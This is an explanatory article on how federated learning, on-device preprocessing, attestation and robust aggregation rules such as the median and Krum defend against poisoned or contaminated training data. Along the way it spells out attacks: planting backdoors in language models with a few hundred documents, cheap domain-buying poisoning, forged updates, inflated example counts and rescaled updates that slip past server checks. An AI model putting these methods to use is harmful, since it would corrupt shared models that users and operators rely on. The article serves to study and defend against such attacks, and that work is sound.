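# Federated learning and on-device preprocessing against contaminated training data: what they protect against and what they leave open

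## How training data is contaminated, and how federated learning changes the route

Developers train a machine-learning model by collecting examples, such as text, photographs or bank transactions, and adjusting the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit them. The training procedure treats good and bad examples alike. Training data is contaminated, in the broad sense, when malicious, mistaken or misplaced content makes it unfit for its purpose.

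Federated learning trains one shared model across many data holders, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without gathering their data in one place. Each holder trains on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model. Federated learning is often combined with on-device preprocessing, in which software on the holder's machine checks, filters, redacts or transforms the data before any training or upload. Both are used mainly to protect privacy. Their value against contamination is less clear, because an operator who never sees the data cannot inspect it.

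### Forms of contamination

Poisoning is deliberate contamination of training data. A common aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs and leaves the model's ordinary accuracy intact. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about the same number of poisoned documents was enough at every model size tested. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model is an impractical amount of text. The team trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text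 as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Gibberish is a fairly harmless output, chosen because it is easy to measure during training. But the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the team fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests after a trigger.

Training data can also become contaminated without an attack. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) mentions users who accidentally mark a recommendation as irrelevant and software that upscales images from cheap cameras. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency with the FBI and other US and foreign agencies, adds missing metadata and duplicate records, which skew what a model learns.

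Private records are a different problem, because they should not be in the corpus even though a model can learn well from them. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés. They also estimated that the face-blurring tool the curators supplied missed at least 100 million real faces.

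Text written by other models can also contaminate training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in a much smaller share, 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Both figures depend on detection software, and the higher one includes text that AI only edited, which may explain part of the gap. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) describes the worry that language models could "choke on their own exhaust and collapse". Developers also train on AI-generated text deliberately, so it is fairer to call it contamination only when it gets in unnoticed.

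When test questions leak into training data, they damage the measurement of a model more than the model itself, because a high score may then reflect memory. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave up on a widely used set of programming tasks it had published in August 2024, calling it "increasingly contaminated". People who build benchmarks often use "contamination" to mean only this kind of leak.

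### The central pipeline

In conventional training, an operator collects data, stores it, cleans it and trains on it. CommonPool illustrates the early steps at web scale. According to Hong and colleagues, its curators took snapshots from 2014 to 2022 from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. They extracted image addresses with their captions and downloaded 16.8 billion images. They then filtered out toxic and sexual content, marked faces for blurring, and removed images that also occurred in evaluation sets, which left 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. They released only a table of addresses, captions and metadata, so anyone who wants the dataset has to download the images again.

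All five forms of contamination can enter during collection. A crawler collects private pages, machine-written pages, wrong captions and copies of test questions without anyone intending harm. Deliberate poisoning takes some planning but little money. The NSA guidance describes two methods. In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys an expired domain that a dataset's address list still points to and puts new content there. Roughly $1,000 is often enough to buy domains for an effective attack, and $60 was enough for one image collection, COYO-700M. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot captures the edit before volunteers can undo it. An attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

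Once the data is stored, an intruder or insider can alter or steal it. Cleaning removes some contamination but can introduce more. If someone upstream switches a field from miles to kilometres and the pipeline does not account for it, every later record is wrong. During training, an attacker who has broken into the system can change the model's parameters directly, without altering the data. But the central operator has a great advantage at every stage because it holds the data. Its staff can search the data for card numbers, compare one supplier's records with another's, delete what looks wrong and train again.

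### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google, with phone data such as photographs and typed messages in mind. They call each participant that holds data and trains locally a client, and the coordinating machine the server. Training proceeds in rounds, typically 500 to 10,000 of them for a model that learns from phones. Avent and colleagues break a round into five steps:

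1. The server selects clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update, the change that local training makes to the parameters.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them by some formula, the aggregation rule. It may drop clients that take too long.
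5. The server applies the combined update to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

The standard aggregation rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. Write $w_t$ for the shared model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of examples on client $k$, $n$ for the total across the clients in the round, and $\Delta_k$ for client $k$'s update. Then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

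McMahan and colleagues write the rule as a weighted average of the clients' finished models, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one.

Suppose three hospitals train a model with a single parameter, whose current value is 2.0. Hospital A has 100 patient records, B has 300 and C has 600, so their updates are weighted by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Local training gives updates of +0.5 at A, +0.1 at B and −0.2 at C, so the largest update has the smallest weight. The combined update is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.04, which changes the parameter to 1.96.

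The weights are justified because, if every client takes one step of gradient descent (a small move in the direction that most reduces its error) on all its local data, the weighted average of those steps is exactly the step that a central operator would take on the pooled data. FedAvg lets each client take many steps before it reports. This loses the exact match but reduces communication, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with single steps. It is not obvious that averaging works for neural networks. When they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, the result was bad, but when both had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full dataset than either original model. Federated learning relies on the second case, since every client in a round starts from the same shared model.

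The paper's experiments assumed honest clients. The paper treats clients that "never respond or send corrupted updates" as outside its scope. Most later research on contamination addresses the problem the paper excluded.

### Phones, institutions and the place of preprocessing

In a cross-device federation the clients are personal devices. Avent and colleagues give a population of a million to ten billion, of which the server selects 50 to 5,000 for a round. A given phone will probably take part only once in a training task, the server cannot address it individually, and 5% or more of the clients in a round drop out. A cross-silo federation has typically 2 to 100 clients, which are organisations such as hospitals or banks. The server knows who they are, and most take part in every round. (Some cross-silo projects split the data by feature instead, as when a bank and a shop hold different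 facts about the same customers. These exchange other intermediate results, and the formula above does not apply to them.)

A bad participant can do more damage in cross-silo federated learning than in cross-device, but it is easier to trace. One bad phone among thousands barely moves the average and may never be selected again. One bad hospital out of ten contributes a tenth of the average, or more if it holds more data, and it can adjust its attack from round to round. However, a cross-silo server can find out which member sent a strange update and contact them, which a cross-device server can't do if it keeps no lasting identities.

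On-device preprocessing prepares a client's raw data for step 3. Every federated system does some, because software must turn stored messages or scans into training examples before it can train on them. At that point the client can also discard malformed records, cap the number of examples from one user, or remove names and card numbers. A device can also preprocess data without federated learning, by cleaning records before uploading them to an ordinary central pipeline. Preprocessing can itself corrupt data on the client. Avent and colleagues give the examples of code that inverts an image's pixels or runs words together, which the server cannot directly detect. They expected organisations to clean their data before training but thought phones were unlikely to.

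### Who can attack, and how

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by their position in the system. A malicious client can read each model that the server sends it, choose its own training settings and replace its update with arbitrary values. Malware with full control of a phone can do the same without the owner's involvement. A malicious server can alter the shared model directly and, without cryptographic protection, can read each client's update. An outsider can intercept traffic or probe the finished model for traces of the training data. Outsiders may also get bad examples onto honest people's devices, for instance by sending messages from which a keyboard app later learns. Research on poisoning concentrates on clients. A corrupt server could also plant a backdoor, but Avent and colleagues point out that central training has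 much the same problem.

A client can poison the shared model in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data and then follows the procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker sends a manipulated update, regardless of what the data would have produced. In the three-hospital example, suppose someone at A swaps the labels on its records, and honest training then yields −0.5 instead of +0.5. The shared parameter ends at 1.86 instead of 1.96. This effect is small, and its size depends on what training can extract from 100 bad records. If A instead skips training and sends +10.9, the combined update becomes 1.09 + 0.03 − 0.12 = 1.00, and the parameter reaches A's target of 3.0. A must know or guess the other updates to hit the target this precisely, but not to push the parameter roughly in the direction it wants. Plain averaging puts no limit on what one client can do.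 Client A could also claim to hold 9,100 records, which would raise its weight from 10% to 91%, and the server could not check the count because it cannot see the records.

So model poisoning includes everything data poisoning can do and probably more. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the data poisoner as a much weaker adversary. But Avent and colleagues suggest that far more clients may be open to data poisoning than to model poisoning. Feeding someone's phone bad examples is likely to be easier than taking over its software.

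Attacks differ in aim as well. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. In the worst case, the attacker controls Byzantine clients, which may send anything, through malice or malfunction. A backdoor attack plants one specific fault without lowering overall accuracy. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds whenever a small visual mark appears in the picture. In another version, the model mislabels every green car, with or without a mark. Attackers can pursue either aim with either method, and the aims can overlap, since a fault that affects enough inputs lowers overall accuracy.

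Khan and colleagues rate backdoors as weaker than untargeted attacks because backdoors affect only some inputs. That ranking makes sense if the measure is lost accuracy, but an operator worried about contamination should probably treat backdoors as the greater threat. A backdoored model passes the tests that would keep a model that had lost 20 points of accuracy from shipping. Backdoors may also need fewer malicious clients, and defences built for untargeted attacks often miss them.

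### Which routes close and which ones move

| Route | Central pipeline | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the raw data | One breach can expose the whole store | No central store exists; a thief must go from client to client |
| Tampering with stored data | An intruder can edit everyone's records in one place | An intruder can edit only the records of clients under attack |
| Central collection of private records | The operator receives and keeps them | They stay with the client, though the model still trains on them |
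| Poisoned examples | Arrive through the web or a supplier | Arrive through clients' own data |
| Manipulated updates | Data suppliers have no such channel | Every client has one |
| Accidental errors | Staff can look for them in the data | Lie on the client, out of the operator's sight |
| Machine-written text, leaked test questions | Arrive with the crawl | Arrive with whatever clients store |

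The real gain is in the first three rows, and it comes from the design without any further defence. McMahan and colleagues describe it as a smaller attack surface, because only the device is exposed, whereas central training exposes both the device and the cloud. The European Union briefing *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) likewise says a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the personal data used to train a federated model. The gain is smaller for institutions than for phones, because a hospital's database is still a large store that someone can break into. It also applies only to raw records, because model updates can reveal some of the private data used to compute them.

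In the other rows, contamination has moved to the clients. Attackers there can also manipulate updates, which someone poisoning web data could not do, and the operator can no longer check one source's data against another's. The NSA guidance lists federated learning as a privacy technique, while its remedies for poisoned data are mostly methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and provenance checks. Those methods require access to the records, which only the client has in a federation, and the client may be the attacker.

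Three additions to the basic design are common. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one participant's data can change the result. The system enforces this limit by clipping updates to a maximum size and adding random noise. A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a computation and lets outsiders verify which program is running. Secure aggregation makes poisoning harder to defend against, because the server cannot inspect individual updates to find a bad one.

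### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers have studied these problems in different ways, which explains much of their apparent disagreement. In a design analysis, they work out who can see and change what, as in the table above. The conclusions hold for any dataset, but they don't include rates. Researchers can establish this way that a client is able to lie about its records, but not how often clients do so or how much harm follows.

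Guarantees for aggregation rules, and proofs that no rule can do better, depend on assumptions, usually about the share of clients an attacker controls and how much honest clients' data differ from one another. If a real federation breaks these assumptions, the guarantee no longer holds, though the method may still work.

Most of the numbers come from simulations. Few researchers have a large number of phones to test on, so they divide a public dataset among simulated clients on their own machines, make some of the clients malicious and measure the damage. This can prove that an attack works in a given setting. It is much weaker evidence that a defence works, because the defence has been tested only against attacks that its inventors thought to try. Re-tests, in which other researchers run a published defence against stronger attacks or on harder data, are therefore valuable even though there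 are few of them.

Only deployed systems show what runs at scale and what resources it takes, but they are poor evidence on poisoning. An operator who reports no attacks may have had none, or may have a model with a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

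## Design analysis: what on-device preprocessing can remove, and whom it binds

Preprocessing software on a phone or in a hospital has access only to that client's records, the current shared model and the rules the operator shipped with the program, so it can remove only faults that show up in them. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, concludes that limited computing power and scattered storage make data faults more frequent, more severe and harder to detect than in central training. It contrasts federated learning with ordinary distributed learning, in which several machines share the work of training on one dataset. Faults in that dataset are at least easy to find, because the whole network has access to the data.

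Engineers also call on-device preprocessing "edge preprocessing", which can mislead because "edge" often means a layer of servers between the devices and the cloud. For example, *Decentralized Edge-Based Detection of Label Flipping Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) presents a detector that runs on edge servers and uses clients' accuracy to identify suspicious ones. This detector defends against clients, whereas on-device preprocessing runs on them.

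### Format and range checks

The simplest operation tests each record against fixed rules, which removes impossible values but not plausible errors. If a hospital records temperatures in Celsius and the program accepts values from 30 to 45, the program will reject 98.6, a normal reading in Fahrenheit, but accept a 38.5 entered in the wrong patient's file.

Preprocessing also needs to be the same at every site. If one hospital scales its image pixels from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 255, each hospital's data can pass its own check, but the two train the shared model on differently scaled inputs. The European Union briefing on federated learning recommends confirming that sensors and format converters work at every site, and that all sites sample and normalise their data consistently. An operator can do much of this by shipping identical code to every client.

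### Duplicate removal

A model that trains on the same passage many times is more likely to memorise and reproduce it, including any private details it contains. A program can easily remove copies within one client's data by computing a short fingerprint of each record and keeping one record per fingerprint. But as *FedRW* (2025) points out, local removal can't find a copy on another client. If a spammer sends the same message once to each of 500 phones, every phone keeps its copy and the model trains on all 500.

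Finding duplicates across clients takes cryptography. Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)*, built a protocol on private set intersection, which lets parties find the items they have in common without showing each other the rest. In tests with 10% to 30% of the data duplicated, removing the duplicates improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by up to 19.62% and cut running time by up to 27.95%. *FedRW* keeps the duplicates but gives them less weight in training.

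*Deduplication-while-Training* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looks for duplicates during training, so that clients can join late or drop out. A separate key server holds a secret number $k$ and helps each client turn a record $m$ into a tag. The client hashes the record, disguises the hash with a random exponent $r$, and sends $H(m)^r$. The key server returns $H(m)^{rk}$, and the client removes $r$ to get the tag $H(m)^k$. Identical records give identical tags, so the aggregation server can match them without reading any text. It lets one client train on the record and tells the others to hold their copies in reserve in case that client disconnects. Only exact copies match, though an operator could substitute a fuzzier method.

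Wang and colleagues' design depends on the assumption that clients may disconnect but are otherwise honest. A malicious client could claim a record that many others hold, report having trained on it, and send any update it liked. The honest clients would then leave their copies unused for that round. Local duplicate removal does not create this vulnerability, because one client's decision has no effect on another's data.

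### Filtering outliers and suspect labels

Wrong labels are harder to find than impossible values, because the program needs an estimate of the right answer. Most methods use the model's output as that estimate. They compute the loss, a measure of how far the output is from the given label, and keep the examples with a small loss. *FedRG* (2026) calls this unreliable for two reasons. Deep networks eventually memorise wrong labels, so the loss on them becomes small and the filter keeps them. Correct but difficult examples often still have a large loss, so the filter removes them. This is likely to happen to examples of a rare disease or an unusual dialect. *FedRG* instead uses geometric relations between examples in the model's internal representation.

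*FedPCA* (2025) first identifies whole clients whose loss is unexpectedly high, then offers two remedies. The client can either leave out all its data or train only on examples the model is confident about. If 30% of a clinic's labels are wrong, the first remedy also discards the 70% that are right.

For text, Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, give a measured result. Their clients hold pairs of questions and answers for fine-tuning a language model. Each client scores a pair by how much the question helps the current shared model predict the answer:

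$$\text{score}(q,a) = L(a) - L(a \mid q),$$

where $L(a)$ is the loss on the answer alone and $L(a \mid q)$ the loss once the model has the question. If an answer has nothing to do with its question, the two losses are about equal and the score is near zero. The client drops pairs below a common threshold, and training starts with the highest-scoring pairs and works down.

Du and colleagues deliberately made half of the training data low-quality and fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, accuracy was 0.681 without filtering and 0.751 with it, against 0.750 for ordinary training on clean data only. When the clients' data differed from one another, filtering raised accuracy from 0.664 to 0.751. On AQUA-RAT, a set of mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 0.205 to 0.290, against 0.299 for clean data. Scoring took about 1% of the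 training time. Some of the gain probably comes from the order of training rather than the filter, but local filtering can undo most of the harm from a large amount of bad data.

The bad data in this test was not designed to get past the filter. Souly and colleagues planted one backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. That gibberish would probably score close to zero, since nothing helps a model predict random text. But their other backdoor, which made a chat model obey harmful requests, used fluent answers that fit their questions, and such pairs should score well. The filter also scores data with the shared model, so once that model has a backdoor, it predicts the attacker's answers more easily and the filter becomes more likely to keep them.

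Checking labels offers even less protection when the labels are correct. Raj P V and colleagues describe clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker can't change any label, perhaps because someone certifies them, and instead makes imperceptible changes to the examples. They consider this attack unworkable where clients' data differ a lot.

### Redaction

Redaction removes private details from the training text. This matters even in a federation, where the raw text stays on the device, because the model can memorise a card number wherever it trains. Programs find card numbers fairly well because the numbers have a fixed length and a built-in check digit. Names are harder to find, and a phrase such as "the only midwife in the village" identifies someone without containing anything a pattern would match.

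The best measurement of how much redaction misses comes from a central pipeline. Hong and colleagues estimated that face-blurring missed at least 100 million faces in CommonPool. A phone has less computing power than a curator's servers, so there is no obvious reason to expect an on-device tool to do better. More importantly, Hong and colleagues could make their estimate because the images were public. Nobody can check which faces blurring missed on a million phones unless the owners agree to share their photographs.

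Redaction also makes the data less accurate, though this may not matter. According to the European Union briefing, an anonymised dataset can be less accurate and still good enough to train on. Real surnames are of little use in training a model to complete sentences.

### Feature extraction

A client can also pass each record through a fixed network and keep only the output. It might turn a photograph into a list of 512 numbers, for example, and train on that list. This removes whatever doesn't affect the output, which can include location tags and much of the background. Wrong labels remain, and so does the effect of any backdoor trigger that changes the 512 numbers.

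On-device feature extraction can even help an attacker who knows the network. In the clean-label attack that Raj P V and colleagues describe, the attacker searches for an altered example that still looks like the original but has features resembling those of a different example. If all clients use the same published extractor, the attacker can run this search on their own computer. Extracted features are also harder for a human to check, because the phone's owner can recognise a bad photograph but not a bad list of numbers.

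### Local noise

A device can add random noise to its data before uploading it, which hides individual values while leaving averages roughly intact. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, apply one such scheme, Basic RAPPOR, to smart electricity meters. The meters upload noisy readings for statistics instead of training a model, but they are a good example of how well noise protects against a dishonest device.

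The meter represents its reading as a row of bits, one for each possible value, with a 1 at the true value and 0 elsewhere. With probability $f$ it replaces a bit with the result of a coin toss. It then reports a 1 with probability $p$ if the bit is now 1, and with probability $q$ if it is 0. If $c_x$ of $n$ meters report a 1 for value $x$, the operator estimates the true share of meters with that value as

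$$\hat{s}_x = \frac{c_x/n - \left(q + \tfrac12 fp - \tfrac12 fq\right)}{(1-f)(p-q)} .$$

With $f = 0.5$, $p = 0.75$ and $q = 0.25$, a meter whose reading is $x$ reports a 1 for it 62.5% of the time, and any other meter does so 37.5% of the time. The formula becomes $(c_x/n - 0.375)/0.25$. On average, an honest meter with the value counts as one meter, (0.625 − 0.375)/0.25, and an honest meter without it counts as zero. A meter that skips the randomisation and always reports a 1 counts as (1 − 0.375)/0.25 = 2.5 meters, and it can do this for every value at once. To recover the average, the operator has to magnify small differences between noisy reports, which also magnifies false reports. Local noise therefore protects honest people's privacy but makes this kind of contamination worse.

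### A cap on examples per client

Federated Averaging weights each client by its number of examples, so a client with a huge dataset can dominate the model. This can happen innocently, as when an automated app on one phone generates thousands of messages a day. A client can also lie about its number of examples, as hospital A does when it claims to hold 9,100 records. In *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) build an attack that uses such false claims, which the server cannot check.

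A cap on the number of examples each client can claim limits the damage. Without one, if 99 of 100 clients hold 100 examples each and the last claims 10,000, the total is 9,900 + 10,000 = 19,900, and the last client has 10,000/19,900, or about 50%, of the weight.

| Cap per client | Weight of the client claiming 10,000 | Weight of each other client |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 0.50% |
| 1,000 | 9.2% | 0.92% |
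| 100 | 1% | 1% |

If the claim is true, the cap wastes data, because a hospital with 10,000 real scans would count for no more than a clinic with 100. *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) proposes a way to choose the cap. The operator assumes that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of clients are malicious and uses an aggregation rule that works as long as malicious clients hold no more than a share $\alpha^*$ of the total weight. The best cap is the largest one at which the fraction $\alpha$ of clients with the most weight together hold no more than $\alpha^*$ of the total.

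With $\alpha$ = 10% and $\alpha^*$ = 50%, the example above gives a cap of 8,100. The ten largest clients then have 8,100 + 9 × 100 = 9,000 of 18,000 examples, exactly half. If ten clients each claimed a million, the cap would fall to 900. These caps are high because the method relies on an aggregation rule that can withstand bad updates with nearly half the total weight. Under plain averaging, a cap of 8,100 would give one client 45% of the influence, so the operator would want a cap much closer to 100.

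Portnoy and colleagues also simulated a single attacker that claimed to have 10 million examples. Two robust aggregation rules failed when the server accepted that number but worked when it capped the counts.

The server can apply the cap itself, unlike the other operations. A client can ignore an instruction to train on at most 100 examples, but it cannot stop the server from weighting its update as if it had 100. But a client with five examples can still claim 100, and an attacker who registers 99 fake clients alongside the 99 honest ones gets half of the weight back.

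### Honest clients run the filter, and malicious ones can skip it

Every other operation so far runs on hardware that the client controls. The operator can ship the code, but someone who has taken over a phone can delete the filter, feed the training program data that never went through it, or write an update by hand without training. In each case the server receives a list of numbers, and nothing in it shows which filters ran. So on-device preprocessing binds only the clients willing to run it. Some server-side measures also depend on clients being honest. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that a server can estimate how many of a client's labels are wrong by testing the client's model, but only "if clients can be trusted".

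Preprocessing is still useful for security. It guards first against accidents, which probably account for most bad data in an ordinary federation. It also helps when an honest client holds malicious data that somebody else sent. A spammer who floods a phone with the same message, for example, has no control over the phone's software and can't switch off its duplicate removal. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz and colleagues suggested that many more clients are open to this sort of data poisoning than to a takeover. A local filter is a real obstacle to such poisoning, but it fails against the client's owner or malware with the owner's powers.

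### Attestation proves which code ran

The server can require the client to prove that it ran the filter. Remote attestation does this with a chip on the client that holds a secret key. The server sends a fresh random number, and the chip measures the running program and signs the measurement and the number together. The server accepts the update only if the signature is valid and the measurement matches the expected program. The fresh number prevents a client from replaying an old proof.

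Companies have built attestation into federated learning systems. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's design for phones, uses Android's attestation to keep out fake devices and altered apps, but says this gives only "some protection" against data poisoning. Intel's *Deploy Federated Learning More Securely with OpenFL* goes further. It describes OpenFL, a framework for federations of institutions, which can run the server's program and each participant's program in a secure enclave, a type of trusted execution environment. A separate component, the governor, attests each program. An authenticated connection can prove that a message came from a particular hospital, but not how the hospital produced it. A tutorial from Intel warns that such connections alone leave participants open to attacks that exploit the distributed system or the learning algorithm.

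If the filter is part of the attested program, a malicious client can no longer skip it. How much this helps depends on how much of the client's work the attestation covers. Sentinel, the system Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) present in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, covers the training run. It records the order in which the program executes its steps and how it uses the important variables. It locks the loaded dataset and settings such as the learning rate before training begins, and it checks that each change to the model follows from a proper training step. An attacker who tampers with the data or the gradients during the run leaves a trace, and the server rejects the update. But a dataset that was false before the program loaded it will pass. Zhang and colleagues state that Sentinel does not directly defend against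 physical attacks, including those through a sensor's input.

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes start the proof earlier, at the sensor. In their system, SLAPP, the operator first has the device prove that its dataset is empty. The device then takes readings when the operator asks for them and proves for each one that the approved code read the sensor and stored the result. When training starts, the secure part of the chip checks that nothing has altered the stored readings since. Their prototype smart meter trained a small forecasting model on five days of hourly readings. They simulated one attacker who changed the stored data before training and another who changed the model afterwards, and SLAPP detected both. SLAPP added about 3% to the running time.

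This chain of proof also makes it much harder for a client to lie about how much data it has. If the operator asks for one reading an hour, a client needs more than 400 days to collect 10,000 readings.

Even so, the chain of proof begins at the sensor. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes exclude attacks on the hardware and on the physical environment that the device measures. The owner of an attested meter can run heaters at three in the morning, and the meter will record the consumption accurately, store it securely and train on it correctly. For typed text, the user is in effect the sensor. An attested keyboard app can prove that someone entered a sentence, but no measurement can show whether the person meant it. In a hospital, a secure enclave can prove that the approved program trained on a certain file, but not that the diagnoses in the file are right, because a doctor or a database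 administrator put them there before the enclave was involved.

Client-side attestation reduces model poisoning to data poisoning, provided the chip and the approved code have no exploitable flaw. The attacker can no longer send an arbitrary update and has to find data that passes the filter and does harm through honest training. This can greatly limit the attacker's influence. In the three-hospital example, hospital A could move the shared parameter to any value by inventing its update, but only from 1.96 to 1.86 by swapping labels. Attestation limits backdoors less, since a few well-made examples may be enough to plant one.

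### What the operator can no longer check, and the substitutes

Each client preprocesses its data separately, which has a drawback even if everyone is honest. In their June 2025 briefing, *TechDispatch #1/2025*, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data protection agency point out that nobody in a federation can compare one data source with another or check the training data as a whole, and that it may be hard to judge whether a source is credible. If one hospital out of ten codes a disease differently from the rest, its own records are consistent, and only a comparison with the others would expose the difference. Kairouz and colleagues similarly note that debugging is especially difficult when developers cannot look at the raw data.

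The briefing lists three substitutes for the missing checks, as ways to assess quality rather than defend against attackers. A dishonest client could satisfy each of them.

**Distribution statistics.** The server asks clients for statistics about their data and gives more weight to those whose data look suitable. It can be more confident when clients are more similar. It can also use private set intersection to find out how much two datasets overlap. But the client computes the statistics, and a dishonest one can invent them. It could report the label proportions expected in that field, or enter well-known public records into the intersection and then train on something else. It may not need to lie, because poisoning 100 of its 10,000 records can change any label's share by at most one percentage point.

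**Model utility.** The server adds one client's parameters to the shared model and measures whether its predictions improve. This test is harder to cheat because the server does the measuring. An untargeted attack would usually fail it, since such an attack is meant to make predictions worse. But a client can plant a backdoor and still pass by training honestly on its good data with backdoor examples added. Its update then improves the shared model on the server's test questions, none of which contain the trigger. The test also requires the server to evaluate clients' updates one at a time, which secure aggregation prevents.

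**Distance metrics.** The server measures how far a client's parameters move during training. Some researchers take a large movement to mean the model learned a lot from good data. According to the briefing, others have found the opposite may be true when clients' data differ, so it may be unclear whether the server should reward large or small movements. A dishonest client can produce either, because multiplying an update by a constant changes its length but not its direction. Suppose the harmful update is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the expected length is about 2. The client multiplies by 0.4 and sends (1.2, 1.6), which moves the model in the same direction by a smaller amount.

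A dishonest client could pass all three tests in the same round by training mostly on ordinary data, reporting typical statistics and scaling its update to a typical length. An honest client with unusual data may have more trouble. For example, a hospital that specialises in a rare disease has atypical statistics, may do little for accuracy on a general test set, and may move the parameters by an unexpected amount. Kairouz and colleagues warn that methods that discard unusual updates have the same problem, because a federation can have a long tail of users whose updates look like noise.

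## Theory: robust aggregation rules and their guarantees

A server that cannot inspect its clients' data can still choose how to combine their updates. Federated Averaging takes a weighted average, which is unsafe whatever the weights. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one Byzantine client can make any linear combination of updates equal any vector it chooses.

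The proof is short. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the updates from $n$ clients, and let the server compute $F = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ with fixed non-zero weights $\lambda_i$. If client $n$ wants the result to be $U$, it sends

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i x_i\Big).$$

The honest terms cancel and $F = U$. A smaller weight for client $n$ doesn't help, because the client can send a proportionally larger update. A weight of zero would help, but the server would first have to identify the client to exclude.

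Suppose four honest clients train a model with one parameter and send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 1.0. If a fifth client sends 100, the mean becomes 20.8. A robust rule should return something close to 1.0 whatever the fifth client sends. Below, $f$ is the number of bad clients, $\delta = f/n$ is their share, and $d$ is the number of model parameters.

### The median and the trimmed mean

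Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter $j$:

$$F_j = \operatorname{median}(x_{1,j}, \dots, x_{n,j}).$$

In order, the five updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, so the median is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the attacker sent a billion instead of 100. As long as bad clients are in the minority, the median lies within the range of the honest values.

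The trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. If $x_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value, then

$$F_j = \frac{1}{n-2k} \sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(i),j}.$$

With $k = 1$ the server drops 0.9 and 100 and gets 3.1/3 = 1.03. If $k$ is at least $f$, any bad value that survives the trimming lies between two honest ones. To set $k$, the operator therefore has to guess an upper limit on the number of attackers, which the median does not require. Both rules tolerate any number of bad clients below half. They also take little computation, since the server only sorts $n$ numbers for each parameter, about $d\,n\log n$ operations in all.

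### Rules based on distance

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which picks one client's whole update. A simpler rule would pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can defeat it. Suppose a sixth client joins the attack, and the attackers send 501 and 101. The mean of all six updates is then 101. The mean always has the smallest total squared distance to the updates, so the server picks the attacker's 101.

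Krum avoids this by leaving distant updates out of the sum. The score of update $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it. The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With five clients and one attacker, each score covers two neighbours. An update of 1.0 has the other 1.0 and one update at a distance of 0.1 as neighbours, so it scores 0.01. The updates 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and 100 scores about 19,582. Krum returns 1.0.

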